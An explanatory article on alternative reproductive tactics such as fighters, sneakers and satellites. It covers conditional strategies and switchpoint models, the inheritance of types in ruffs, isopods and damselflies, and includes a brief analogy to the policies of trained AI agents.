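# Alternative reproductive tactics and condition-dependent fighting strategies

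## Males that fight, males that avoid fighting, and four ways to explain the difference

Alternative reproductive tactics are distinct ways in which members of the same sex and species obtain matings. In the best-known cases, some males fight rivals for access to females, while others mate without having to win a fight. Biologists have described such tactics in insects, mites, crustaceans, fishes, frogs, lizards, birds and mammals, and have disagreed for decades about what makes some males fight and others avoid it.

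One example is the New Zealand giraffe weevil (*Lasiorhynchus barbicornis*), a long, thin beetle that gathers on sick or dead trees, where the females drill holes for their eggs. Males joust with their elongated snout, the rostrum. They are 15 to 90 mm long, and the larger male wins 90% of contests, according to *Directional selection on body size but no apparent survival cost* (LeGrice, Tezanos-Pinto and colleagues, 2019). Large males guard a female and fight off others. In Science News' *Sneaky little giraffe weevils beat big rivals*, the biologist Christina Painting recalls watching an 80 mm male stand over a female for more than an hour. When he moved away, she saw that a tiny male had been underneath him the whole time, waiting to mate.

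Painting and Holwell (2014), in *Flexible alternative mating tactics by New Zealand giraffe weevils*, found that males under 30 mm often sneaked but readily fought opponents of their own size or smaller. (A University of Auckland thesis, *Sex and conflict in the New Zealand giraffe weevil*, puts the limit at 40 mm.) The same small male may therefore sneak or fight depending on his rival's size.

*Alternative reproductive tactics and life history phenotypes* (Taborsky and Brockmann, 2010) describes many of the versions found in other species. A fighter contests mates by force. In *Onthophagus* dung beetles, large horned males guard the mouth of a tunnel that holds a female. A sneaker mates unnoticed, as small hornless males of the same beetles do by digging a side tunnel. A satellite waits near a fighter and mates when he can. In the ruff, a wading bird, pale satellites stay close to dark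 males who display on a shared mating ground. The dark males seem to benefit, because some females prefer to mate where two males stand together. A female mimic gets past a fighter by resembling a female. Some bluegill sunfish males spend a year or two as sneakers, then become mimics at four or five years old, when they have reached the size of a mature female. Females have alternative tactics too. A digger wasp may dig her own burrow or take over another female's.

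Taborsky, Oliveira and Brockmann, in *The evolution of alternative reproductive tactics* (2008), reserve the term for discontinuous differences, so a population in which every male fights, some a little harder than others, would not qualify. The discontinuity can be in behaviour alone. Giraffe weevils, for example, do not fall into long-snouted and short-snouted classes, but fighting and sneaking are distinct behaviours.

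Shuster (2010), in *Alternative Mating Strategies*, uses arithmetic to explain how competition for mates lets unconventional males spread. Suppose that the sexes are equal in number, each female mates once, and the males that mate average three females each. Two-thirds of the males then get no mates. When a few males take most of the matings, other males can gain a good deal from any tactic that lets them mate without beating those few.

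### Tactics, strategies and status

Biologists long used "strategy" and "tactic" interchangeably. *Alternative reproductive strategies and tactics* (Gross, 1996) proposed a way to separate them. A tactic is what an individual does or becomes, such as fighting or sneaking. A strategy is the inherited rule that determines which tactic it uses. "Fight if large, sneak if small" is a single strategy with two tactics, and so is "fight with probability 0.3 and sneak with probability 0.7". The animal need not plan anything, since the rule may work through a growing larva's hormones as well as an adult's eyesight.

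Taborsky and colleagues treat "tactic" and "strategy" as synonyms because researchers usually observe only the tactic and know little about the genes behind it. Their caution about the evidence is fair, but without separate terms it is hard to ask whether fighters and sneakers follow the same rule.

A second distinction is between an animal's size or condition and its status, meaning its competitive ability relative to its rivals. Gross gives an example with two groups of the same organism. In one group, a 10 cm individual sneaks and a 15 cm individual fights. In the other, a 5 cm individual sneaks and a 10 cm individual fights. The two 10 cm animals use different tactics because one is the smaller in its group and the other is the larger. Small giraffe weevils fit the same pattern when they sneak past larger males and fight equal or smaller ones.

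Status can matter even where males never compare themselves with one another. A dung beetle larva, for example, develops with or without horns depending on its own body size. An individual's threshold is the size at which it changes tactic, although the cue may be something other than size, such as diet or crowding. The switchpoint is the status at which the two tactics yield equal fitness, with a different tactic doing better on each side of it. An individual's threshold need not match the switchpoint.

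The payoff is fitness, or how many offspring an individual leaves compared with others in the population. A fitness function is a curve that shows a tactic's fitness at each level of status. Under status-dependent selection, the better tactic depends on the individual's status. Under frequency-dependent selection, a tactic's success depends on how common it is. For example, fighters may do well while they are rare but badly once they are common enough to spend their time fighting one another. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone in the population follows it.

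### Four explanations

Fighters and sneakers may carry different gene variants. Biologists call such inherited types "alternative strategies" because each type follows its own rule. If this explanation is right, sons should inherit their father's tactic in the ratios that genetics predicts, and changing a young male's food or rivals should not change his type. The types should also have equal average lifetime success in the long run, since otherwise the more successful one would replace the other. In 1996, Gross found only a few candidates, including the ruff and a marine isopod, a small crustacean with fighters, female mimics and sneakers. Researchers have since added others. *Alternative mating strategies in the Wellington tree weta expressed via genetic polymorphism* (2024) argues for including the weta, a large New Zealand insect.

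A mixed strategy would produce the same proportions of fighters and sneakers without inherited types. In Taborsky and Brockmann's example, a population with inherited types might have 70% fighters and 30% sneakers. With a mixed strategy, every male would carry the same rule, which makes him fight 70% of the time and sneak 30%. A fighter's sons would then be no more likely to fight than other males, and feeding or starving a male would not change his odds of fighting. Frequency-dependent selection should again make the two tactics equally successful on average. When Gross reviewed the evidence, nobody had documented a mixed reproductive strategy within one sex.

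The third candidate is a conditional strategy, a single rule that produces different tactics in different conditions. If a male's condition changes before he has committed to a tactic, his tactic should change too. Average success may well differ between the tactics, because males do not choose freely between them. A small male who sneaks does better than he would by fighting, even if he does worse than a large fighter. Sneakers could also do better on average than fighters. Gross infers that this may be true of coho salmon, because the faster-growing juveniles are the ones that mature early and sneak.

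Sons may resemble their fathers even under a conditional strategy, because body size runs in families and size is the cue. Thresholds can also vary genetically. Taborsky and colleagues note that in the mite *Rhizoglyphus robini*, fighters sire a higher proportion of fighters, but a poor diet during development also reduces the number of fighters. Family resemblance is therefore weak evidence for inherited types unless breeding shows distinct variants passing from parent to offspring.

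Average mating success is also hard to interpret. Painting and Holwell watched individual males for an hour at a time and found no effect of rostrum length on the number of copulations. LeGrice and colleagues then followed marked weevils daily over two periods of about a month and found that larger males mated more often. Larger animals also had higher estimated survival, so small males did not appear to compensate by living longer. The later result fits poorly with inherited types and a mixed strategy, while either result could be consistent with a conditional strategy. However, both studies counted copulations, and females store sperm, so the numbers of offspring might show a different pattern. Shuster objects more broadly that many claims of lower success among sneakers leave out the conventional males that never mate, which inflates the average for fighters.

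The last explanation is an aggressive drive, an internal urge that builds up or persists by itself and pushes the male to find an outlet for it. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed the best-known version. On this view, males differ because the urge is stronger in some of them, or because some have gone longer without a fight. The theory's characteristic prediction is that a male should become readier to fight the longer he has gone without fighting, and perhaps go looking for an opponent, even if his size, his rivals and the available females stay the same. Relatives should resemble each other only if the strength of the urge is heritable. The theory makes no particular prediction about the average success of fighters and sneakers.

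### Why the explanations can overlap

Inherited types, a mixed strategy and a conditional strategy are possible rules for assigning tactics to males. A drive is a mechanism inside a male that produces the fighting. Any rule needs some mechanism, so a conditional explanation and a drive explanation can both be true. For example, "fight if large" could operate through a hormone that gives large males a standing urge to fight. Finding the mechanism, however, does not reveal the rule. Gross describes an experiment on tree lizards, which have two male colour types. Males castrated on the day they hatched all grew up as one type, and nearly all males given added testosterone grew up as the other. The hormone clearly affects which type a male becomes, but the experiment does not show whether a gene variant or the hatchling's condition normally sets the hormone level.

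A conditional rule for fighting conflicts only with a stronger drive theory, in which the urge to fight builds up whatever the circumstances and must eventually come out. If a male follows a conditional rule, there is no reason to expect him to attack merely because he hasn't done so recently.

In *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026) object that Gross's three categories sort animals by how their forms develop, which does not explain why selection preserves more than one form. They see condition dependence and frequency-dependent selection as compatible, because frequency-dependent selection can act on tactics that arise through condition dependence. This seems right, and it means that showing that a male's tactic depends on his condition does not by itself explain why both tactics persist.

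The distinction between rule and machinery also applies to trained AI agents. An agent's policy, the mapping from what it observes to what it does, corresponds to a strategy. Training corresponds to natural selection, and reward, the score that training is meant to increase, corresponds to fitness. An agent with a single policy can attack in some situations and hold back in others, so an attack does not by itself show that the agent generally tends to attack.

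The checks that separate the explanations work best in a fixed order, because the later results are hard to interpret without the earlier ones. Unequal success, for example, means one thing if the types are inherited and another if they are not. For animals the order is:

1. Work out at what status a male should fight, so that there is a prediction to test.
2. Use breeding and pedigrees to find out whether the types are inherited.
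3. Locate the size or other cue value at which males switch, and see whether it moves when their rivals change.
4. Establish when in life a male takes up his tactic and whether he can reverse it.
5. Measure whether each male does better by his own tactic than he would by the other.
6. Hold status and circumstances constant and test whether time without fighting makes a male readier to fight.

Trained agents come after the animals, with changes to their training and their situation in place of breeding and feeding.

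## Working out when a male should fight

Predicting which males should fight requires knowing what each would gain by fighting and what he would gain by the alternative. Most later work uses or disputes Gross's version of this comparison, parts of which were older. Gross cites a 1980 essay by Richard Dawkins for the term "conditional strategy". He credits Geoff Parker, who published on the subject in 1982 and 1984, with recognising that males gain equally from the two tactics at the point where the better tactic switches from one to the other. Gross added a model in which the gain from each tactic depends on the male's status.

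### Two payoffs for every male

Let *s* stand for a male's status, from 0 for the weakest male to 1 for the strongest. The model needs two fitness functions, one for fighting and one for sneaking, both measured in offspring. The fighting curve should climb steeply, because strong males win most contests and weak males lose most. The sneaking curve should be flatter, since a sneaker doesn't have to beat anyone. It may also start higher, because a sneaker can avoid burdens that Taborsky and colleagues list, including signals that attract predators as well as females, nest building and care of the young.

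If the curves cross once in this way, the crossing is the switchpoint. Males below it do better by sneaking, and males above it by fighting. If the curves never cross, one tactic is better for every male and the other should disappear.

For example, suppose that males' status, *s*, is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a male fathers 4*s* offspring by fighting or 1 + *s* by sneaking. The switchpoint is where 4*s* = 1 + *s*, which gives *s* = 1/3.

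| Status | Payoff from fighting | Payoff from sneaking | Better tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Sneak |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Sneak |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | Equal |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | Fight |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Fight |

If every male follows the better tactic for his status, fighters have an average status of 2/3 and leave an average of 2.67 offspring, while sneakers have an average status of 1/6 and leave 1.17. Although fighters leave more than twice as many offspring, a male of status 0.2 would do worse by fighting, leaving 0.8 offspring instead of the 1.2 he gets by sneaking. Fighters do better on average partly because they are stronger, and a weak male would not gain that strength by fighting.

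### Why the less successful tactic persists

Selection can preserve a tactic that yields less than half as many offspring as the alternative, because males inherit the rule for choosing a tactic and not the tactic itself. A rule's success is its average across carriers of every status. In the example, a rule of always fighting would give its carriers 2 offspring on average, and a rule of always sneaking would give them 1.5. The conditional rule gives 2.17, because two-thirds of its carriers fight for an average of 2.67 and one-third sneak for an average of 1.17. A mutation that made every carrier fight would therefore be selected against, even though fighters average more offspring than sneakers.

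Sneaking persists in this way only while some males do better sneaking than fighting. *Spatial structure could explain the maintenance of alternative reproductive tactics* states the general requirement that different tactics must be best in different conditions, and that all of those conditions must keep occurring. Status is relative, so some males will always have the lowest status, although the gap between them and the strongest may shrink.

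The same calculation suggests that real animals may not switch at exactly the predicted point. If males in the example switched at 0.43 instead of 0.33, their average would fall from 2.17 to 2.15, a loss of less than 1%, because the two tactics work almost equally well for the males who use the wrong one. Selection on the threshold is therefore weak close to the switchpoint, and a small mismatch between threshold and switchpoint is little evidence against the model.

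Biologists often say that a sneaker "makes the best of a bad job", a phrase that Schradin and Lindholm (2011) trace to Dawkins's essay. The phrase fits the male of status 0.2 well if the "bad job" is his low status, but it is less apt for sneaking in general. Gross objects that researchers had simply assumed that sneakers do worse on average. Even where they do, the gap may be modest. He reports that in horseshoe crabs, satellites, typically older males in poor condition, fertilise about 40% of a female's eggs, while paired males fertilise roughly 60%.

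A further difficulty arises if sons tend to use their father's tactic, as they will when condition runs in families. The more successful fathers then leave more sons like themselves, and their tactic might seem bound to take over. Gross and the mathematician Joe Repka showed in 1995 that it need not. Wiegmann, Angeloni and colleagues (2004), in *Negative maternal or paternal effects on tactic inheritance under a conditional strategy*, restate their model and extend it. Let *p* be the share of males using the more successful tactic, and *r* the number of offspring each of them leaves for every one left by a male using the other tactic. Let *a* be the share of their sons who use the successful tactic, and *b* the share of the other males' sons who do so. The share in the next generation is then

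*p*′ = [*pra* + (1 − *p*)*b*] / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)].

As long as each kind of father has some sons of both kinds, neither tactic disappears. The equation has exactly one equilibrium between 0 and 1, and the population returns to it after a disturbance.

Wiegmann and colleagues apply this to smallmouth bass. Males that are large at three years old spawn then, and smaller ones delay. Only 11% spawned at three, although they averaged 4,506 eggs in the nest, compared with 1,081 for males that delayed. Males that spawn at three don't take over because most of their sons delay. A male who delays is bigger when he finally breeds, and bigger males spawn earlier in the season, which gives their sons longer to grow before the end of their first year. The sons of males that spawn at three start later in the season and are still small at that age. Wiegmann and colleagues calculate that at least 89% of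 these sons must delay for the proportions to stay stable. They deduced that figure from the model, since nobody had followed the sons, and egg counts don't measure surviving offspring. The case still shows how two tactics can persist together despite a large difference in average success.

### Five marks of a conditional strategy

Gross lists five characteristics by which to recognise a conditional strategy:

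1. The individual makes a "choice" or "decision" between tactics.
2. The decision depends on some aspect of the individual's status.
3. All individuals have the same genetic basis for the decision.
4. The tactics have unequal average fitness, but equal fitness at the switchpoint.
5. The individual gets higher fitness from the tactic it chooses than it would get from the other.

He acknowledged that no study had yet demonstrated all five in one species. They also don't deserve equal weight. The third is stricter than the reasoning requires, because males could inherit somewhat different thresholds and still each follow a conditional rule. *The status of the conditional evolutionarily stable strategy* (2007) finds faults both in Gross's model and in a critique of it by Shuster and Michael Wade, and turns to threshold models that allow for such genetic differences.

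Under a conditional strategy, fighters and sneakers are likely to have unequal average success, but they don't have to. Suppose that males range evenly in size from 0 to 1, and that a male of size *s* gains *s* by fighting and 1 − *s* by sneaking, perhaps because small bodies are good for hiding. The switchpoint is 0.5, and fighters and sneakers both average 0.75. A researcher who concluded from these equal averages that the types were inherited would be wrong.

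The fifth mark is the central one, but it is hard to check because it concerns the offspring a male would have had if he had used a different tactic.

### When success depends on how many males sneak

So far a sneaker's payoff has depended only on his own status. But sneakers also compete with one another, so their success usually falls as they become more common, as Falk and colleagues note. A full model therefore has to find a switchpoint and a proportion of sneakers that are consistent with each other. Repka and Gross's 1995 model includes the effects of both status and the proportion of sneakers.

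In the invented example, suppose fighting still yields 4*s*, but sneaking yields 1.5 + *s* − *p*, where *p* is now the share of males who sneak. Status is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a threshold of 0.3 means that 30% of males sneak, and *p* equals the threshold. At the switchpoint, *s* therefore equals *p*, and the two cancel out. This leaves 4*s* = 1.5, so the switchpoint is 0.375.

The threshold settles there because selection raises it when too few males sneak and lowers it when too many do. If only 20% sneak, sneaking yields 1.3 + *s* offspring, which is more than fighting yields for every male below 0.43, so males between 0.2 and 0.43 would do better to sneak. If 60% sneak, sneaking yields 0.9 + *s*, and males between 0.3 and 0.6 would do better to fight. At the equilibrium, fighters average 2.75 offspring and sneakers 1.31, so frequency dependence has not made the averages equal.

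If a gene instead made its carriers sneak whatever their status, both sneakers and fighters would be found at every status from 0 to 1. With the payoffs just given, fighters would average 2 offspring and sneakers 2 − *p*. The sneakers would do worse at any frequency and die out, even though the same payoffs keep 37.5% of males sneaking under a conditional rule.

Inherited sneakers can persist only if they do better on average than fighters when sneakers are rare. Suppose the payoff from sneaking were 2 + *s* − 2*p*. Sneakers would then average 2.5 − 2*p*, which equals the fighters' 2 when a quarter of males sneak. Sneakers would increase below that frequency and decline above it. A mixed strategy in which every male sneaks with probability 0.25 would balance at the same point. Inherited types and mixed strategies therefore both require equal average payoffs. Gross cautions that equal success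 measured in the field may be a coincidence unless there is evidence that success falls as a tactic becomes common. He knew of only two field studies of frequency-dependent selection on such tactics.

Even in the balanced population of this last example, a male could follow a better rule. When a quarter of males sneak, a sneaker of status *s* averages 1.5 + *s* offspring, so any male below 0.5 does better by sneaking. A mutant who sneaked below 0.5 and fought above it would average 2.38 offspring, compared with 2 for everyone else. If males can gauge their status easily, a conditional rule should often displace the alternatives. This may partly explain why Gross found hundreds of apparent conditional strategies and so few of the other kinds.

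A stable rule is not necessarily good for the males who follow it. In *Modeling alternative mating tactics as dynamic games* (2008), Lucas and Howard simulate frogs in which some males call to attract females and others, called satellites, wait nearby to intercept the females. On each night of a season lasting up to 50 days, a male can call, wait as a satellite, leave to feed, or hide. His best choice depends on his energy reserves, his age, the date and what the other males are doing. To find the stable rule, they start with a guess about how many males call and how many wait each night. They then work backwards from the end of the season to find a single male's best choices, simulate a population that makes those choices, and repeat until the best rule for a single male is the one the population already follows.

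When satellites mate half as often as the older callers, older males with good reserves call and one-year-olds wait beside them. When Lucas and Howard raised the satellites' success to 80% of the callers', the chorus lasted only nine days. Callers stayed away because they would lose too many females to satellites and still risk predation, so satellites had no one to wait beside and stayed away too. Every male would have done better if all had called early in the season, but such a chorus could not last because a male who sometimes waited as a satellite would have done better still.

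### What moves the switchpoint

Anything that changes the payoff of one tactic more than the other moves the switchpoint. Injury is the simplest case. If it lowers every fighter's payoff by half an offspring in the original example, the condition becomes 4*s* − 0.5 = 1 + *s*, and the switchpoint rises from 1/3 to 0.5. Males between those two values should stop fighting, although neither their strength nor that of their rivals has changed. If injury lowers the payoff by 2 offspring or more, no male gains by fighting. The shift is smaller where sneakers also compete with one another, because each additional sneaker lowers the payoff of sneaking. In the frequency-dependent example, the same half-offspring reduction moves the switchpoint from 0.375 to 0.5.

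An injury harms a male's reproductive success mainly by preventing later matings, so it should matter less when he has less of his breeding life left. The same reasoning applies to energy in the frog model. Two-year-olds will not breed again, so they keep calling with smaller and smaller reserves as the season runs out. One-year-olds may have another season, so they become quicker to leave the chorus. An old male might therefore do well to fight at a status at which a young male should not.

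Predators can push the switchpoint either way, depending on which tactic exposes a male more. Gross cites an experiment in which male guppies courted less and sneaked more when a model predator was present, presumably because courting makes them easier to catch. A predator that caught sneakers more easily would favour fighting. The effect of crowding also depends on which tactic it hinders more. It may make a territory harder to hold, which favours sneaking, or it may hinder sneakers more, which favours fighting. Gross reports that in the mite *Caloglyphus berlesei*, density affects the potential success of fighters and non-fighters, and males adopt a tactic according to both density and their own size.

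In these examples, individuals respond to their surroundings during their own lives. If males cannot detect a change in their surroundings, their thresholds can follow the switchpoint only by evolving, which takes generations. Young and colleagues (2023) treat this evolution as slow enough to ignore when they model short-term changes in populations that share one conditional strategy. Croll, Egas and Smallegange (2018), in *An eco‐evolutionary feedback loop between population dynamics and fighter expression*, suggest that in species whose fighters kill their rivals, fighting may also alter its own payoff by changing the size of the population.

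### Populations without a single switchpoint

The model's clearest prediction is that, if there is one switchpoint, nearly all males above it should fight and nearly all those below it should not. Real populations often don't fit this prediction. Lee (2005), in *Alternative reproductive tactics and status-dependent selection*, points out that many studies find a relationship between status and tactic but not this clean division.

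Lee keeps the idea that payoffs depend on status but adds differences in the quality of what males compete for. As an invented example, suppose four males choose in order of status, and there are two territories, one worth 5 offspring and one worth 1.5. Sneaking beside the good territory yields 2 offspring for the first sneaker and 1 for the second. The strongest male takes the good territory. The second male sneaks, because 2 offspring is better than the 1.5 he would get from the poor territory. The third would get only 1 by sneaking, so he takes the poor territory, and the weakest male sneaks. In order of status, their tactics are territorial, sneaker, territorial, sneaker. A researcher who knew the males' status but not the quality of their territories might think they had chosen at random.

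The example also shows why Lee considers it misleading to call sneaking "the best of a bad job" without qualification. The second male leaves more offspring by sneaking than the third does by defending a territory. Payoffs vary widely within each tactic, and the two ranges can overlap.

Some strong males also complicate matters by using both tactics. *Should Attractive Males Sneak* gives the example of red-winged blackbirds, in which males with nests of their own often father young in their neighbours' nests. These males choose whether to add sneaking to the usual tactic, so a single switch point between the two doesn't describe their choice.

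Lee's objection weakens a common test of conditional strategies without ruling them out. A scatter of tactics across the range of status neither refutes a conditional strategy nor establishes a mixed one. But a model with enough switchpoints could fit almost any scatter, so researchers testing Lee's version have to measure territory quality and predict from it where the tactics should alternate. Lee expects rules with a random element to become more common as the number of switchpoints increases.

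### What happens when the threshold can evolve

A recent dispute shows what can go wrong when modellers fix the threshold without checking whether it benefits the males. Knell and Parrett (2024), in *Alternative reproductive tactics and evolutionary rescue*, simulated populations in a steadily changing environment to find out how sneaking affects the chance of evolutionary rescue, in which a population adapts fast enough to escape extinction. A male's condition, on a scale from 0 to 1, depended on his resources and on how well his genes suited the environment. In the main simulations, males with a condition below 0.25 became sneakers.

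Sneaking can slow adaptation by letting poorly adapted males breed, and it did so when weak males both sneaked and competed in contests. When sneakers stayed out of contests for life, however, rescue became more likely. Knell and Parrett explain that every contest was then between males in fairly good condition, so the best-adapted males fathered more of the next generation.

In *Do alternative reproductive tactics facilitate evolutionary rescue?*, Riederer and Weissing (2025) reran the model and found that the result depended on the threshold. At 0.25, most of their 30 simulated populations survived. At 0.20, all 30 died out, though this took somewhat longer than the original simulations had run. When the threshold started at 0.25 but could evolve, it fell to low values, and sneaking no longer prevented extinction.

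The switchpoint explains why, because selection favours sneaking only among males who gain at least as much from it as from contests. These males would have taken few matings from the best males anyway, so their withdrawal does little to speed adaptation. The rescue in the original simulations depended on males sneaking when they would have done better to fight.

The mating rules made that mistake a serious one. Every female mated with a fighter, and only some also mated with a sneaker. With the settings in Knell and Parrett's illustrative runs, sneakers would father only about 10% of the offspring when they made up 40% of males. As fighters became scarcer, each fighter's share would rise while each sneaker's stayed the same. Riederer and Weissing also let females mate with several sneakers when fighters were scarce. Sneaking then failed to prevent extinction even with the threshold held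 at 0.25, because it no longer kept poorly adapted males from breeding.

Their criticism limits the original result to a narrower set of cases. Real thresholds may lag behind a rapidly changing environment. Riederer and Weissing accept that a threshold left too high could then help a population survive in the way Knell and Parrett describe, though one left too low could hasten extinction.

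## Checking whether the types are inherited

The switchpoint can explain which males fight, but only if males follow a conditional rule. A male whose genes make him a fighter will fight at any status, even when sneaking would work better for him. The obvious way to check for inherited types is to compare sons' tactics with their fathers', but the result is easy to misread.

### Why sons may resemble their fathers under either explanation

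Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences between individuals. Because size runs in families, sons may resemble their fathers in tactic even under a conditional rule. Gross therefore calls it a fallacy to treat the heritability of a tactic as evidence of inherited types.

Suppose males above average size fight and the rest sneak, and genes account for half of the variation in size. If mating is random, about 58% of fighters' sons will fight, compared with 42% of sneakers' sons. This difference would be statistically clear in a sample of several hundred sons, even though no gene for fighting exists.

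Comparing the sons of fathers of nearly average size would help show whether males follow a size-based rule or inherit their type. Under the size-based rule, a father just above the average and one just below it use different tactics, yet about half of each father's sons would fight. About 70% of the sons of an exceptionally large father (two standard deviations above the average) would fight. If the types were inherited, a son's chance of fighting would depend on his parents' gene variants, and fathers of equal size but different type could have very different proportions of sons that fight.

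Gross therefore asks for evidence of Mendelian segregation, the pattern that results when each parent carries two copies of a gene and passes on one of them at random. Suppose one copy of some variant is enough to make a male sneak. If the father has one copy and the mother has none, half of their sons will be sneakers on average, while parents without the variant will have no sneaker sons. If males instead followed a rule based on size, there would be no reason to expect these ratios.

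Breeders can also check that changing a young male's condition does not change his type. However, a negative result is evidence only about the conditions the experiment varied. An experiment that varies only food, for example, will miss any effect of rivals on a male's type.

Gene mapping compares the DNA of many males of each type to find places where the types consistently differ. If males follow a conditional rule based on size, mapping may reveal variants that affect growth, but it should not reveal a variant that nearly all sneakers carry and nearly all fighters lack.

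### Ruffs

All of this evidence exists for the ruff. Lank reports in *Ruff Project*, a summary of research he began in 1984, that 84% of males are territorial fighters called independents, 14% are satellites, and about 1% are faeders, small males that mimic females. Males keep the same role for life.

The types differ in size. *A dominant allele controls development into female mimic male and diminutive female ruffs* (Lank, Farrell and colleagues, 2013) reports that the average minimum weight in a captive flock was 158 g for independents, 148 g for satellites and 129 g for faeders. These differences once left open the possibility that a male's type depended on his condition, and that a chick that grew badly became a satellite because he was unlikely to win fights.

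In a study published in 1995, David Lank and his colleagues tested this idea by breeding ruffs in captivity. A chick's pattern of growth had no detectable influence on his type. The pedigrees fitted a model with a single gene that has two variants, which Farrell, Burke and colleagues (2013) restate in *Genetic mapping of the female mimic morph locus in the ruff*. One copy of the satellite variant makes a male a satellite, and independents have no copies. Growth is only one condition that might matter. Lank also planned to vary young males' social experience in their first year, to see whether they tended to develop into whichever type was scarce around them.

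The faeders allowed a cleaner test of inheritance because the captive flock had none until 2006. Lank and colleagues then introduced two faeders caught in the Netherlands and bred them, and later four of their faeder sons, with females from the flock. Of the 42 sons, 55% were faeders. Independents and satellites had produced 171 sons since 1985, and none was a faeder. A dominant variant takes effect in a single copy, so if each faeder father carries one copy, about half of his sons should be faeders, while independents and satellites should have no faeder sons.

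Nearly half of the faeders' daughters (48% of 40) were unusually small, even though females do not compete for mates as faeders do and gain no obvious benefit from being small. The gene variant that makes males faeders evidently reduces body size in both sexes, so a faeder's type determines his size. In dung beetles, by contrast, males go without horns because they are small.

In *Testosterone-induced male traits in female ruffs*, Lank, Coupe and Wynne-Edwards (1999) gave females testosterone implants, which quickly produced male courtship behaviour and breeding plumage. Some females behaved like independents and others like satellites, in proportions that matched those among their brothers and half-brothers. According to Lank, nearly all daughters of independents behaved like independents, while daughters of satellites were evenly split between the two types. Testosterone triggered the male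 behaviour, but the females' genes determined which kind. The effects wore off, and the females bred normally in later years.

Breeding experiments can show that a type is inherited without revealing where the gene lies. In 2013, Lank and colleagues thought the satellite and faeder variants were probably in different places, because a genetic map showed no sign that they were close together. Sequencing later showed that they are two versions of the same chromosomal inversion, a stretch of DNA flipped end to end.

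An inversion seldom exchanges pieces with the unflipped version, so the genes inside it pass from parent to offspring as a block. Loveland, Zemella and colleagues, in *A single gene orchestrates androgen variation underlying male mating morphs in ruffs* (2025), estimate that this block contains about 100 genes and arose about 3.8 million years ago. The faeder version is older, and the satellite version arose only about 70,000 years ago through a rare exchange of DNA. Birds with two inverted copies die, so every satellite and faeder also carries one ordinary copy. The 1995 model had allowed about 10% of satellites to have two copies of their variant.

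### How one enzyme separates the types

Independents have high levels of testosterone in their blood. Satellites and faeders have little testosterone but high levels of androstenedione, a weaker hormone. Loveland and colleagues looked for a gene within the inversion that could produce this difference. The best candidate was *HSD17B2*, which codes for an enzyme that converts testosterone into androstenedione.

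The researchers made each type's version of the enzyme and measured its efficiency, defined as its maximum speed divided by the testosterone concentration at which it reaches half that speed. The efficiency was 4.89 for the independents' version, 6.66 for the satellites' and 16.29 for the faeders'. The satellites' version has nearly five times the maximum speed of the independents', but it needs over three times as much testosterone to reach half its maximum, so it is only modestly more efficient. Replacing one amino acid in the independents' enzyme with the one that satellites and faeders share doubled its efficiency.

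Satellites and faeders have little testosterone in their blood, but their testes unexpectedly held seven to eight times more than those of independents. *HSD17B2* seems to explain this, as it was almost inactive in the blood of independents but highly active in that of satellites and faeders. These males can therefore make the testosterone they need for sperm production and break it down before much of it reaches the rest of the body.

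The blood comparison used only nine males, but the differences were extreme. The enzyme may also account for the difference in aggression, but this is less certain because Loveland and colleagues did not alter the gene in living birds, and the inversion contains many other genes that could affect behaviour. They say only that the hormone difference may underlie the difference in aggression.

### Flexibility within an inherited type

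Males of the same inherited type may behave differently in different settings. Spezie, Dinya and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct space-use patterns are associated with alternative reproductive tactics in lekking ruffs*, tested how much ruffs adjust their behaviour to the birds around them. In the 2023 and 2024 breeding seasons, they kept groups of five males in 4 by 5 metre arenas with 15 or 16 females. Some groups contained only one type, and others had three independents, one satellite and one faeder. Software tracked the males on video, and in 2024 the researchers also took five blood samples from each male.

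Satellites and faeders could have claimed territories when independents were absent, but they showed no sign of doing so. The areas they used did not shrink or move apart, and they stayed closer to other males than they did in mixed groups. Their testosterone remained low. The males were already adults, so the experiment tested whether they could change roles, not how they had acquired them. It measured use of space as a proxy for territorial defence and did not count threats or attacks.

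Independents were more flexible. Their core areas shrank towards the middle of the season, when mating peaked, and expanded again afterwards. They also kept smaller and more stable areas in groups of five independents than in mixed groups. The mixed groups had fewer independents as well as a satellite and a faeder, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of fewer fighting rivals from the effect of the other types. Changes in an individual's testosterone did not correspond to changes in his use of space, although the hormone data came from a small sample.

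Earlier field studies had found a bigger difference among independents. Young males and those in poor condition often fail to secure a territory and wander between display sites instead, though they can take up a territory later. Spezie and colleagues regard this as a conditional tactic within an inherited type. Age did not explain the variation in their own experiment, but the experiment could not test the idea well because the males could not move between display sites.

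A ruff's genes therefore determine whether he can become a territorial fighter, while his age and condition affect whether he holds a territory, so neither "genetic" nor "conditional" alone describes the whole species. Behaviour is even more flexible in the swordtail *Xiphophorus nigrensis*, a fish with inherited types. Spezie and colleagues cite experiments in which sneakers could switch to courting when researchers removed the larger males.

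The evidence on reproductive success is less complete for the ruff. Inherited types should do equally well in the long run, but in 1996 Gross found no measurements for ruffs that covered both mating success and differences in life history. Females complicate the comparison because they carry the variants too. Giraldo-Deck and colleagues (2022) report in *Intralocus conflicts associated with a supergene* that captive faeder females lay less often, produce smaller eggs and lose more offspring than females without the inversion. They infer that faeder males must do better than average to make up for this. If so, equal success among the three kinds of male would be evidence that the faeder variant was disappearing.

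### Isopods and damselflies

The fighters, female mimics and sneakers of the marine isopod *Paracerceis sculpta* are also inherited types. Shuster and Wade attributed them to three variants of a single gene and concluded in 1991 that the three types had equal mating success.

Gross doubted the second conclusion because nobody had measured paternity for every combination of males and females, and the calculations left out differences in how fast the types matured and how many died while dispersing. Nor had anyone tested whether a type did worse as it became common. These objections do not affect the evidence for inheritance. In *Territorial-sneaker games with non-uniform interactions and female mate choice*, Sherratt, Beatty and colleagues (2025) still use the isopod as their example of inherited types, in contrast to dung beetles.

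Sherratt and colleagues focus on *Mnais* damselflies, in which orange-winged males defend egg-laying sites and clear-winged males usually sneak. Crosses have produced the ratios expected from a single gene. But where two of the species live together in central Japan, almost all males of one species are clear-winged, and many of them defend territories. They do not court females as orange-winged males do, and they still sneak opportunistically. A gene can therefore determine a male's wing colour without determining his tactic.

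### Side-blotched lizards and the missing third variant

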